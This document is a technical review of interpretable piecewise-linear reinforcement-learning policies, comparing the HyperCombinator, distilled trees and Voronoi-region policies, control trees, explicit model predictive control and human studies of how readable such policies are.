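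For the large network, Wabartha and Pineau tested no L1 penalties between 10⁻⁵, which barely hurt performance, and 10⁻⁴, which ruined it. They also trained a network with one layer of 32 units, which earned almost no reward, but they used only penalties of 0.1 or more, at least a thousand times the weight that ruined the large network. An L1 penalty also targets the number of regions only indirectly, because a network can have many zero weights and still have many regions along the robot's path. The L1 penalty didn't work in these experiments, but a penalty on the regions themselves might do better.

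### Imitating a dense policy

A small network might still manage the task if it were trained to imitate a better policy. Wabartha and Pineau trained three SAC policies on Cheetah run and kept the best one as the teacher. They labelled each of the million states it had encountered during training with the finished teacher's action, then trained students with one hidden layer of 32 units to reproduce those actions.

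The students' errors on the stored states fell, but they failed badly when they controlled the robot, and none earned much more than about 120 points. Varying the batch size and adding an L1 penalty didn't help. Wabartha and Pineau suspect that such small networks can't avoid errors in a few key states.

Another possible explanation is the training data. A student that makes a small error ends up in a slightly different state, where it may make a larger one, and it soon reaches states that the stored data don't cover. How much this matters depends on the task. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) reports that small errors quickly compound into failure when balancing a pendulum but have little effect in Mountain Car, where a car has to escape from a valley. Running is probably more like balancing. The stored states also include many from early in the teacher's training, before it could run,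 so the students used part of their limited capacity on situations that a competent runner rarely encounters.

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student controls the robot, the teacher labels the states that the student reaches, and these states join the training data permanently. Wabartha and Pineau tried something similar, but it made no difference. After every 80 updates, they ran the student for ten episodes and trained it on the 10,000 resulting states, but then went back to the stored data.

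Full DAgger can work much better. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) used it to train trees of linear functions that kept 78% of a dense teacher's return on HalfCheetah. The students' collapse is therefore stronger evidence about this way of imitating than about what a simple policy can do. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that other kinds of distillation exist. Training an HC8 on the same stored data would also have helped show whether the collapse came from the data, in which case the HC8 would have failed too, or from the small dense network.

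### A comparison with tree policies

Wabartha and Pineau also compared the HyperCombinator with π-PRL, a method by Qiu and Zhu that learns a tree-structured policy. It searches over possible trees while training their parameters, then picks the most probable tree and fine-tunes it. Wabartha and Pineau put a linear function in every leaf to make the policies comparable.

On Cheetah run, π-PRL's average return was still below 400 after 15 million steps, 15 times as many as HC8 had. The best seed peaked at 450. The search ended with a policy that had no branches, which is a single linear function.

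This result is weak evidence about trees, because π-PRL trains with TRPO, an older algorithm than SAC. When Wabartha and Pineau trained an ordinary dense network with TRPO for ten million steps, it also levelled off just below 400. They then adapted π-PRL to train with SAC, which is a better test. This version kept up with HC8 for the first 200,000 steps and then fell behind, even though it had the advantage of blending the actions of several leaves.

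Even the second test favours the HyperCombinator, because Wabartha and Pineau had chosen its settings on this task. For π-PRL, they reused the SAC settings and used half of the million steps to search for a tree. A version of π-PRL tuned for Cheetah run, or given more time, might have narrowed the gap. Their results do support the narrower claim that the HyperCombinator is easier to combine with SAC and needs no search over structures.

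### Compact policies since 2024

Later work suggests that the number of linear functions a policy needs depends strongly on the task. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* reports that a policy with about six functions nearly matched its dense teacher in Mountain Car (91 points against 94), but one with about 117 scored well below its teacher on a two-legged walker (226 against 313). A variant that placed its regions at random used about 364 functions on the walker and scored 195, so using more functions doesn't guarantee a better policy.

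Those policies imitate a dense teacher, whereas the HyperCombinator learns the task directly. In *SPLIT-PO*, Hellouin de Menibus (2025) also trained policies directly on the task, using trees that have linear leaves and can switch off their own branches. The best tree scored 285 in Lunar Lander, against 287 for a dense network, but needed more experience. The tree for a simpler pendulum task also learned more slowly, taking about 500 episodes to reach a score that the dense network reached in 350.

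In Lunar Lander, where the scores were nearly tied, pruning had reduced the tree to one leaf, which is a single linear rule. That rule was enough to land the spacecraft, so the result provides no evidence about how much performance is lost by replacing many linear functions with a few.

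## Can the choice between linear pieces be read as well?

Suppose a car's policy sets its acceleration with two linear rules. When the road is clear, the acceleration is 0.5 × (12 − speed), which keeps the car close to 12 metres per second. When an obstacle is less than 20 metres away, it is −0.4 × speed. At a speed of 10, the first rule gives +1 and the second gives −4.

The distance to the obstacle determines whether the car speeds up or brakes hard, but its coefficient is zero in both rules. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, an exact list of contributions attributes all of the −4 to the car's speed. This correctly describes the braking rule, but someone investigating why the car braked might conclude that it was going too fast, even though at the same speed on a clear road it would have accelerated.

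The explanation still lacks the condition that selected the rule. For this car, the condition is a single comparison, 15 < 20, which also lets a reader work out what would have changed the decision. For the HyperCombinator, the condition is hard to extract from its gate, which is larger than the whole SAC actor. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé raise this objection to an earlier policy by Akrour and colleagues. They accept its linear sub-policies as explanations, but not the neural network that chooses between them.

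The gate's choice can be partly inspected. If the gate uses ReLU units, the difference between its two highest scores is a linear function of the features within each of its linear regions, so a backward pass gives exact coefficients for the choice as well. Suppose the braking score minus the cruising score is 20 − distance. The coefficient of distance is then −1, and at 15 metres braking wins by 5. In a large gate, though, these coefficients hold only until one of its units switches. The HyperCombinator therefore moves this limitation of dense policies from the action to the choice of sub-policy.

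Gradient readings of a dense policy can also miss the effect of distance. A ReLU network is continuous, so it has to replace the switch with a steep ramp. If the ramp ran from 19 to 21 metres, the acceleration at a speed of 10 would climb from −4 to +1 over those two metres, and the distance would have an average coefficient of 2.5 there. At 15 metres, its coefficient could be zero. Methods that compare the state with a baseline do better if the baseline lies on the other side of the switch. For example, changing the distance from 50 metres to 15 changes the acceleration from +1 to −4, so these methods attribute −5 to the distance. A user who doesn't know about the switch may not choose a suitable baseline.

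### Trees that test one feature at a time

The most direct remedy is to replace the gate with a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to the state and follows the results to a leaf. An early version was the linear model U-tree, which has a linear function in each leaf instead of an ordinary tree's fixed output. Liu and colleagues used it in 2018 to explain trained policies on simple control problems.

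*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains such a tree directly on the task instead of using it to imitate a network. In these Interpretable Continuous Control Trees, each question compares one feature with one threshold, like the car's test of distance. Each leaf uses only a few features, and the designer fixes how many in advance.

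One of their trees for Lunar Lander uses a single feature in each leaf. Its leftmost path applies when the left leg is not touching the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. The main engine's action is then 2.1 × angle + 0.2, and the side engines' action is 9.8 × angle − 0.5. Leg contact and the two velocities have coefficients of zero in this leaf, as distance did in the car's rules, but the reader can still see their role because they appear in the conditions along the path.

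The path doesn't show how much each condition mattered. To find out, the reader has to follow the other branch and compare the actions. If the leaf on the other side of the angular-velocity test gave almost the same action, that test would have had little influence on this decision.

Hard yes-or-no questions give a tree the same zero-gradient problem as a hard gate. Paleja and colleagues start each question as a weighted sum of all the features and harden it in two steps whenever the policy acts. In their example, two features have values 2 and 3, their weights are 2 and 1, and the subtracted constant is 1. The first step keeps only the largest weight, which leaves 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. A soft tree would convert this 3 to a 95% probability of going left. The second step instead sends the tree left because 3 is positive. The resulting question is whether the first feature exceeds 0.5.

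Both steps use the straight-through estimator, as the HyperCombinator's gate does, and the leaves select their features the same way. The policy that collects rewards during training is therefore the same policy that a person will read.

Hardening a tree only after training can produce a readable policy that differs from the trained one and performs much worse. When Paleja and colleagues trained soft trees with linear leaves and then hardened them, the average return fell from 1,000 to 84 on a pole-balancing task and from 289 to −127 on Lunar Lander.

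Paleja and colleagues also found that their trees performed worse when trained with the Gumbel noise used to train the HyperCombinator's gate. With all features available in the leaves, adding the noise lowered the return from 301 to 277 on Lunar Lander and from 477 to 413 on a lane-keeping task. With two features per leaf, the lane-keeping trees trained with the noise failed completely. They used the same settings with and without the noise, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result fits Wabartha and Pineau's suspicion that the noise makes their own policies' returns more variable.

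### How well control trees perform

Paleja and colleagues trained the trees with SAC on six tasks, with five seeds per task. In three of the tasks, the policy controls one vehicle in simulated traffic and has to keep all the traffic moving smoothly. The table gives the average return, with the finished policy's parameter count in brackets.

| Task | Tree, two features per leaf | Tree, all features in each leaf | Mid-sized dense network | Large dense network |
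|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 (29) | 1,000 (13) | 1,000 (121) | 1,000 (67,329) |
| Lunar Lander | 258 (101) | 301 (165) | 289 (222) | 299 (68,610) |
| Lane Keeping | 459 (125) | 477 (253) | 468 (407) | 478 (69,377) |
| Single-Lane Ring | 122 (125) | 121 (765) | 122 (709) | 122 (77,569) |
| Multi-Lane Ring | 1,280 (205) | 1,249 (2,189) | 1,240 (3,266) | 1,012 (83,458) |
| Figure-8 | 1,089 (125) | 994 (509) | 1,078 (1,021) | 1,104 (73,473) |

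*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, a shorter paper by Paleja, Niu and colleagues with the same results, reports that the trees beat dense networks by up to 33% with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. Both figures describe Multi-Lane Ring, but they come from different comparisons. The 33% is the best tree's margin over the average of three dense networks, the smallest of which scored only 646. The 300 to 600 refers to the largest network. The best of the three networks scored 1,240, about 3% less than the best tree, and had about 12 times as many parameters. These counts also leave out the weights that a tree discards after training. During training, a tree with sparse leaves is about the size of the mid-sized network.

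The trees therefore roughly match dense networks on these tasks, which is still a good result for policies short enough to write on one page. The HyperCombinator has no results with a readable gate. But none of the six tasks involves a legged robot, and dense policies have had their clearest advantage over simple ones on legged robots.

Trees with sparse leaves perform somewhat worse. On Lunar Lander, trees with eight leaves had an average return of 190 with one feature per leaf, 258 with two, 276 with three and 301 with all eight. A return above 200 counts as a successful landing, so the one-feature trees, the easiest to read, fell slightly short on average. Adding leaves improved returns less than adding features did.

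Paleja and colleagues also distilled the large dense network into ordinary trees with fixed outputs. Without DAgger, which adds states the student reaches to its training data, these trees did badly even with up to 256 leaves. With DAgger, a tree with 16 leaves scored 1,114 on Figure-8, slightly more than its dense teacher. Because each leaf's output is fixed, every coefficient is zero and a list of contributions would be empty. Features affect the output only by determining which leaf is chosen.

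A more realistic test simulates a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan, with 19 features describing the car and the traffic around it. The best tree, with four leaves and 49 parameters, earned a return of 911 and made no unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. A dense network with 46 parameters earned 907 with 13 unsafe lane changes, and one with 862 parameters earned 901 with none. The other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes, so a readable policy can still be unsafe, though its faults should be easier to find.

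### Checking a tree's behaviour

When each question in a tree tests only one feature, some guarantees are easy to prove, such as that a car never accelerates when an obstacle is near. Each leaf covers a box, meaning that every feature has a lower and an upper limit (possibly infinite). Within a box, a linear function is largest when every feature with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every feature with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. One pass through the tree finds all the boxes, and one calculation per leaf finds the range of actions, so the time grows in proportion to the number of leaves times the number of features.

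Suppose the car from the start of this section has a speed between 0 and 30. The braking rule then gives a value between −12 and 0, so the car never accelerates when an obstacle is within 20 metres. Paleja and colleagues note that this kind of check is NP-complete for dense networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

The HyperCombinator falls in between. An engineer can compute the range of each sub-policy over a box just as easily, and if every sub-policy is acceptable there, the gate's choice doesn't matter. But the car would fail this test, because the clear-road rule can output as much as +6. The engineer would then have to prove that the gate never selects that rule near an obstacle, which means verifying a large dense network.

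Even for a tree, the result only bounds the action in a given state. Whether the car stops in time also depends on its brakes and what the obstacle does.

Some boundaries depend on a combination of features. Whether a falling pole can still be caught, for example, depends on its lean and velocity together. A tree that tests one feature per question can only approximate such a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and every extra step needs another question and another leaf.

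### Regions around reference points

In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost and colleagues instead divide the state space into regions called Voronoi cells. Each linear sub-policy has a reference point, and the policy uses the sub-policy whose reference point is nearest to the current state.

The method starts with one sub-policy and a dense policy to imitate. The dense policy runs repeated episodes, and each sub-policy learns to reproduce its actions in one region. Every 20 or 50 episodes, depending on the task, the method checks for places to split regions. It steps through the latest episode, averaging the imitation error since the path entered the current region. If the average exceeds a limit and the state is far enough from the region's reference point, that state becomes a new reference point with its own sub-policy. Every 100 episodes,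 the method also merges neighbouring regions if none of their coefficients differs by more than a threshold.

Deproost and colleagues repeated the distillation many times on two tasks with two features each. In Mountain Car, the distilled policies had an average return of 93.5, the same as the dense policy, and the best of them had 32 regions. The other task was to cross a square while avoiding a pit in the middle. The best distilled policy had 13 regions, but the average return fell from 16.6 for the dense policy to 12.7 for the distilled ones. About one run in seven did badly, averaging about −8, and Deproost and colleagues observed that the policy failed to avoid the pit from several important states.

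The 32 rules for Mountain Car contain a real case of the zero-coefficient problem. Two of them have reference points at almost the same position in the valley:

| Reference point | Force |
|---|---|
| Position −0.510, velocity 0.040 | −1.117 × position + 1.050 × velocity + 0.340 |
| Position −0.534, velocity −0.020 | 0.668 × position + 0.130 × velocity − 0.641 |

At its own reference point, the first rule gives a force of 0.95, almost full power to the right. The second gives −1.00, full power to the left. The forces have opposite directions because the car is moving in opposite directions at the two points. But velocity contributes only 0.04 to the first force and −0.003 to the second, while position contributes 0.57 and −0.36, although it has hardly changed. Ranking the features by contribution would therefore wrongly identify position, rather than velocity, as the main reason for the difference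 in direction.

The velocity's role is easy to see in the three-rule Mountain Car policy from their later, critic-driven method. In the middle region, the force is −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567. At a position of −0.573, a stationary car pushes left with a force of 0.51. At the same position and a velocity of 0.03, the velocity term adds 1.2, so the car pushes right with a force of 0.69.

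With a few large pieces, a feature's influence tends to show up in the coefficients, but more of it can move into the choice of piece as the pieces become smaller and more numerous. This is a reason to prefer short lists of pieces, in addition to their being quicker to read.

### Using the critic to place the regions

The critic-driven method chooses new regions differently. Deproost and colleagues record 100 episodes of the dense policy and keep its critic. Within each region, they take the states far from the reference point and use the critic to score the actions the linear sub-policy would take there. They keep at least half of these states, those with the lowest scores, group them into clusters, and place new reference points at the clusters' centres. The method has no merging step.

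Using the critic to place regions mostly reduced the number needed. On Lunar Lander, the method used about 56 regions and scored 155 points, while random placement used about 152 and scored 161. The dense policy scored 162. On the square with the pit, the method averaged fewer than four regions and random placement more than six, with nearly equal returns.

The method's use of the critic has a weakness. A low score for the linear sub-policy's action can mean that the action is bad or that the state is bad whatever the policy does, as when a lander is about to crash. Adding regions in such states would not help. Subtracting the critic's score for the dense policy's action from this score would separate the two cases.

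The number of regions, 56, also seems to depend more on the method than on the task. Paleja and colleagues landed the same spacecraft using trees with eight leaves and got a much higher return, although they trained their trees directly instead of imitating a weaker policy.

Deproost and colleagues consider the borders between regions hard to interpret. A state belongs to the region whose reference point is closest, so explaining the choice means comparing the distances to all the neighbouring reference points. They suggest that future versions should split along single features, as trees do. The distances also depend on units, because they combine position and velocity.

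More features would make this worse. Deproost and colleagues point out that two states can count as similar when they differ in only one feature. For a car with 20 measurements, a clear road and a blocked one might differ only in the distance to the obstacle, so the nearest reference point could easily be the same for both.

### Sloping boundaries and merged leaves

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use trees whose questions can test weighted sums of features, which allows diagonal boundaries. Their method, ORCAID, distils a dense policy into a tree of this kind with a linear function in each leaf. To choose a question, it generates many random boundaries through recorded states, fits a linear function on each side of each boundary, and keeps the boundary with the smallest total error. If that error is still too large, a search algorithm adjusts the boundary. The method then removes any coefficient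 that barely affects the fit.

Finally, it merges neighbouring leaves when one linear function fits both about as well as two did. For Mountain Car, only two rules remain, and they perform as well as the dense policy. With the features rescaled from 0 to 1, the first rule sets the force to 0.8 × position + 0.4, and the second sets it to 0.6 × position − 0.5 × velocity − 0.9.

Merging leaves makes the actions easier to read but the choice between them harder to follow. The list of rules is now very short, but the conditions are longer. The first rule applies if any of three conditions holds, and each can involve a weighted sum of position and velocity. Velocity has no coefficient in the first rule, so it can affect the force there only through these conditions.

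Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested ORCAID on nine tasks, the hardest of which was HalfCheetah. ORCAID's returns were at least as high as those of ordinary decision trees and the rule-learning method RuleFit. Cubist, an older method that combines one-feature conditions with linear functions, came close to ORCAID's returns and may have done slightly better on HalfCheetah, but its models were larger on every task. Six language models rated ORCAID's rules as more interpretable than the alternatives in most comparisons, but these ratings can't replace tests with people.

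They also used the rules to look for weaknesses in the dense policy. They mirrored a rule, so that a response to leaning left became a response to leaning right, and let it override the dense policy in the mirrored situation. If the return went up, the dense policy had been handling that situation badly. On HalfCheetah, the return rose in 14% of attempts, by at most 2.9%. The gains are small and come from many random attempts, but the rules don't have to describe the network's reasoning correctly to be useful here, because running the altered policy shows whether the return improves.

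### When a good imitation gives the wrong reasons

Rudin's warning that two models can agree for different reasons also applies to imitated policies. Suppose that in every recorded state, the car ahead has its brake lights on when it is within 20 metres. A dense policy might brake because of the lights, while a tree trained to imitate it splits on distance. The two would agree in all of those states, but the tree's explanation, that the policy braked because the distance was below 20 metres, would be false of the network. Nobody would notice the error until the policy met a nearby car with broken brake lights.

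Agreement with the original policy doesn't even reliably predict how well an imitation performs. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled policies with discrete actions into decision trees and into logistic regressions, which give each action a linear score and choose the highest. For one Lunar Lander policy, the tree chose the same action as the original in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%. Yet the tree earned only 46% of the original's return, while the logistic regression earned 198%. The tree differed from the original less often, but its differences apparently did more harm. The logistic regression clearly didn't behave like the original either, since it earned about twice the return.

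Logistic regression is also interesting because its choice between actions is itself linear. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples from the game Ms. Pac-Man, action 6 scored 4.89 and action 0 scored 3.84. The difference of 1.05 is a sum of contributions from the features, so a reader can see what favoured action 6. A gate that scored its sub-policies this way would be as readable as the sub-policies. However, it would have only one flat boundary between any two sub-policies, which would be enough for the car but perhaps not for a running robot.

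The Ms. Pac-Man policies also show that a choice is readable only if the features it uses are readable. Qian and colleagues give the tree 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. In one decision, the tree takes action 7 because feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97, and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A reader can follow these steps, but the features have no names to explain what they represent.

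A method can also deliberately depart from the original policy. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli train a linear imitation to give each action about the same probability as the expert policy does, while favouring actions with a high advantage. An action's advantage is its expected return minus the expected return of following the expert in that state. Copying the expert exactly matters little when several actions are about equally good, but when one is much better, the imitation should choose that action.

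Adding the advantage makes sense for a model that can't copy everything. On a modified pendulum task with 100 possible actions, it raised the average return and made returns more consistent. In Mountain Car, plain imitation was already good enough.

But what improves the imitation's return can also make it a worse description of the expert, because it may leave out what the expert does when little is at stake, including the features it uses there. In a test on financial trading, the linear policy reduced to a simple rule: buy if buyers want more units at their best price than sellers offer at theirs, and sell short otherwise. The expert's importance scores were spread over most of its features. Dispoto and colleagues see the rule as a pattern that those scores had failed to reveal. It could equally be a simpler strategy that happens to make money in the same market. Checking the moments when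 the expert traded against the rule would help decide between these interpretations.

None of this matters much if the imitation replaces the original, because the distance is then the real reason the car brakes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest deploying their rules in place of dense policies for this reason. We then need to test whether the imitation does the job well enough. That is much easier to test, but imitations sometimes fail, as did the policies that fell into the pit.

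### Exact regions from control engineering

Control engineers have long used piecewise-linear policies whose regions they can derive rather than learn. In model predictive control, the controller has a model of the system and plans several steps ahead. It looks for the actions that minimise a cost without breaking limits such as a motor's maximum torque, applies the first action, and then plans again. If the model is linear and the cost is quadratic, engineers can solve this problem in advance for every state at once, which is called explicit model predictive control. Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, give the form of the solution:

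action = Kᵢx + rᵢ whenever Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ,

where i is the number of the region, Kᵢ holds its coefficients, rᵢ is its constant, and the inequalities Aᵢx ≤ bᵢ describe its flat sides. Unlike the HyperCombinator's actions, these never jump at a boundary.

The regions also have a meaning, because each corresponds to a different set of limits that the plan runs into. Suppose the best force for balancing a pole would be 20θ + 3ω, but the motor can't push harder than 2 in either direction. If the controller plans one step ahead and has no other limits, there are three regions. When the sum is between −2 and 2, the coefficients are 20 and 3. The force is 2 when the sum is above 2 and −2 when it is below −2, and both coefficients are zero in these two regions. At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, the sum is 2.9, so a small change in either feature has no effect. A reader can see why from the region's condition, since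 a sum above 2 means the motor is already at its limit.

The number of regions can grow quickly with more features, more limits and longer plans. In Braniff and Tian's work, a pendulum with two features and a chemical reactor with four need seven regions each, but another example has more than 2,000. With that many regions, an engineer can still look up the exact conditions and coefficients for any one state but can't read the whole policy. The solution is also limited by the accuracy of the linear model behind it.

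Braniff and Tian convert such a policy into a neural network, called a YANN, that computes exactly the same actions. Its first three layers work out which region the state is in, and the last two apply that region's linear function. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, since real systems are rarely linear. They add a small trainable network to each region's linear function, with initial weights that cancel out, so training starts from the original policy.

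Training doesn't change the regions, but within each one the action becomes a linear function plus the output of the added network, so the coefficients no longer account for the whole action. On the reactor, the average cost over ten test episodes fell only from 94.3 to 92.2. On the pendulum it fell from 271 to 26, but nearly all of the improvement came from two of the ten episodes, where the cost dropped from about 1,350 to 127. In the other eight, the linear policy was already as good as the trained one. An engineer who wanted to keep the policy readable could try adding networks only in the regions where the linear functions fail.

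## Do people understand these policies better in tests?

Most papers on interpretable policies call a policy interpretable because of its form, such as a short tree or a small number of coefficients. A few research groups have tested simulatability directly by giving people a policy and a state and asking them to work out the action. People did better with decision trees than with networks, but networks are at a severe disadvantage when people have to calculate the output by hand. Experiments on linear models also suggest that seeing the coefficients can make people worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

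### A tree, a list and a network for the cart-pole

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) reports an online questionnaire in which 15 people were given three cart-pole policies. The policies were a decision tree with a fixed action in each leaf, a decision list, and a neural network. To use a decision list, the reader works down a series of conditions and takes the action attached to the first one that holds. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how understandable and usable the policy was.

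Participants rated the tree and the list well above the network and finished sooner with both (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). The speed result is very consistent for such a small group. The reported test statistic implies an agreement of 0.87 among participants' rankings of the three policies by speed, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

The network was much simpler than a real dense policy. It had no activation functions, and Silva and colleagues had binarised its weights to make the calculation less frustrating. The cart-pole network they started from also had no hidden layer. A network without hidden layers or activation functions is a linear policy, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. The study therefore shows that people prefer a tree with fixed actions to a simplified linear rule. This is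 a bad sign for compact piecewise-linear policies, because each piece is also a linear rule, and usually a longer one.

The gap would presumably have been larger with the original weights. Participants saw the network with those weights after the questionnaire and consistently said they would have given up if they'd had to use it. But Silva and colleagues report only ratings and times, not how many actions people got right, so a policy that people misread quickly and confidently would have scored well. The three policies also weren't equally good controllers. The tree averaged 499.5 points out of 500 and the list 414. The original network scored 500, but there is no evidence that the binarised one could balance the pole.

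### Driving policies worked out by hand

The user study by Paleja and colleagues is closer to the question, because their control trees have a linear function in each leaf. They gave 34 people a tree, a paragraph stating the same kind of rules in words, and a network. For each form, participants worked out the car's action in three states. Each action had two parts, acceleration and lane changing, so the accuracy score ran from 0 to 6. Some participants had policies for the I-94 highway and others for the multi-lane ring road, and some also saw a picture of the traffic.

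On the I-94 policies, participants calculated the tree's output more accurately than the network's (p < 0.05). They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both more interpretable (p < 0.001). The ring road results followed the same pattern. The tree and the paragraph didn't differ significantly on any measure, which suggests that the rules helped, rather than the diagram. The evidence is weakest for accuracy, especially because fewer than 34 people contributed to each set of results, as each participant saw only one of the two roads.

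Practice didn't help people, who were most accurate and fastest on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first states had fewer cars. The picture of the traffic didn't improve accuracy or ratings either.

Participants received the network's parameters and had to calculate its output themselves. Paleja and colleagues call it a multi-layer perceptron, another name for a dense network, but don't give its size. Even the smallest network they trained on I-94 would have been laborious to work through. Its 46 parameters are consistent with 19 inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, which would take 42 multiplications per state. Their best I-94 tree has 49 parameters but needs only two comparisons and four multiplications, because the reader can ignore every branch and leaf that doesn't apply.

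The study therefore mainly shows that a tree's output is easier to calculate by hand. Engineers examining a dense policy are unlikely to multiply matrices on paper, since software can give them its local coefficients. Neither this study nor the one by Silva and colleagues tested whether people who have those coefficients understand a network less well than a tree.

### The explanation people like and the one that helps

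High ratings aren't good evidence that people understand a policy. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), 231 people watched short videos of a simulated car on a highway and predicted its next actions. They made four predictions without help, then repeated them with an explanation of the policy. Each person received the explanation in one of four formats: a decision tree, a plain English description, a simplified and indented version of that description, or a program made of if-else statements.

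In Tambwekar and colleagues' study, people given the tree got about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four predictions about the car right than people given either text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, so choosing an explanation by ratings alone would have left people worse at predicting the car.

The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computing experience predicted better from the simplified text than from the tree, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". Tables of coefficients probably require at least as much technical background as a short program, so results from the general public may be a poor guide to how well a control engineer would use them. An engineer's success with a table also wouldn't show that a passenger or an accident investigator could read it.

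### What visible coefficients did for a linear model

The most careful evidence on linear functions comes from a study of apartment prices rather than control tasks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were visible or hidden. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could have caused differences between the groups.

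In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of 12 more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the 12:

| Model shown to participants | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's |
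|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 |

Seeing the model's coefficients made people much better at guessing its output when there were only two. When there were eight, people who saw them guessed slightly worse than people who didn't. Those who didn't see them presumably got a rough idea of the model's behavior from its predictions for the practice apartments and for the test apartments they had already guessed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned to test whether the visible eight-feature model was the hardest to predict, but it was again the hardest in their second experiment, which used 750 new people and prices ten times lower.

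People didn't follow the model more closely when they could see its coefficients. Doing so would have helped them, since the model's estimates of ordinary apartments were more accurate than theirs. In the first experiment, people said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the hidden eight-feature one, but their estimates didn't reflect that confidence. The second experiment found no such difference in confidence.

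The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it predicted far too high a price for the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The most important result for safety is that people who could see this coefficient stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't (p = 0.003), even though the coefficient explained the error. The second experiment had the same result. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, showing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people moved away from the prediction.

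The other two experiments suggest why. When participants priced every apartment before they were introduced to the model, those who could see its coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the mistake. In the last experiment, the difference also disappeared among participants who saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice that the apartment was unusual. They also suggest that in the first two experiments, people who could predict the model's high price may have become anchored to it.

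Engineers checking a robot have more training and time than online participants who were paid $2.50, but they could make the same kind of mistake. If a faulty sensor reports an impossible knee angle, the contributions will account exactly for the resulting torque, and an engineer absorbed in the coefficients might not notice that the angle is wrong.

Experts can misunderstand these policies too. Wabartha and Pineau had the exact coefficients of their own cart-pole policy, but their explanation of the cart's velocity contradicts control theory. This is a single case, but it shows that someone can read a coefficient correctly and still misunderstand how it affects the cart's behavior.

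### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes that a computer can measure. One method rewrites each policy as a plain program that carries out one operation at a time, then measures the program's size and how long it takes to choose an action. The rewriting makes the comparison fairer because computers normally do many of a network's multiplications at once, whereas a person has to do them one by one. Running time represents the effort of working out a single action, and program size represents the effort of reading the whole policy.

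In 2025, researchers applied this method to about 40,000 policies distilled from neural networks. Trees ran fastest, but small networks sometimes had the smallest programs. No type of policy gave the best trade-off between readability and return on every task: a network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree did best on Pong.

The two measures can rank policies differently because a tree uses only a small part of its program for each decision, while a network uses all its weights. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 questions, but choosing an action requires only six. A network with a few units can therefore be shorter than a large tree and still take longer to run.

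Trees run faster, and people in the user studies also finished sooner with them. This only modestly supports running time as a measure, because calculating an action by hand is nearly the same task as running the program. A bigger weakness appears in the apartment experiments, where the eight-feature model has the same program whether or not people can see its coefficients. Neither measure could therefore have predicted that seeing the coefficients would make people worse at catching a mistake.

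Another possible measure is verification time, the time software needs to prove a guarantee about a policy. It rises steeply as networks get larger, because the software may have to consider a huge number of on-off combinations of units. Verification time matters to an engineer who needs such a guarantee, but it is a less convincing measure of human understanding. Software can quickly check a tree that has a thousand leaves and tests one feature at a time, but nobody could keep that tree in mind.

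### What a compact policy asks of its reader

How readable the HyperCombinator looks depends on whether the comparison includes its gate. The table compares it with the dense SAC policy on Cheetah run, which has 17 features and 6 motors. The second column assumes the reader works out the whole action by hand, and the third assumes software supplies the coefficients for the current state.

| Policy | Multiplications, everything by hand | Multiplications, coefficients supplied | Coefficients in its linear functions |
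|---|---|---|---|
| Dense SAC policy | About 1.07 million | 102 | About 97,000 in one episode |
| HC8 | About 2.1 million | 102 | 816 in total |
| HC64 | About 2.2 million | 102 | 6,528 in total |

If the reader has to work through the gate, HC8 takes about twice as much work as the dense policy, and it would do worse on both running time and program size. If software supplies the coefficients, the two policies need exactly the same arithmetic. In either case, HC8 would have no advantage over a dense policy in the tests that Silva and colleagues and Paleja and colleagues used, where people work out one action at a time.

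Each motor's command also depends on 17 coefficients, about twice the eight that people struggled with in the apartment experiments. Paleja and colleagues consider a linear function of many features uninterpretable, so they limit the number of features in each leaf.

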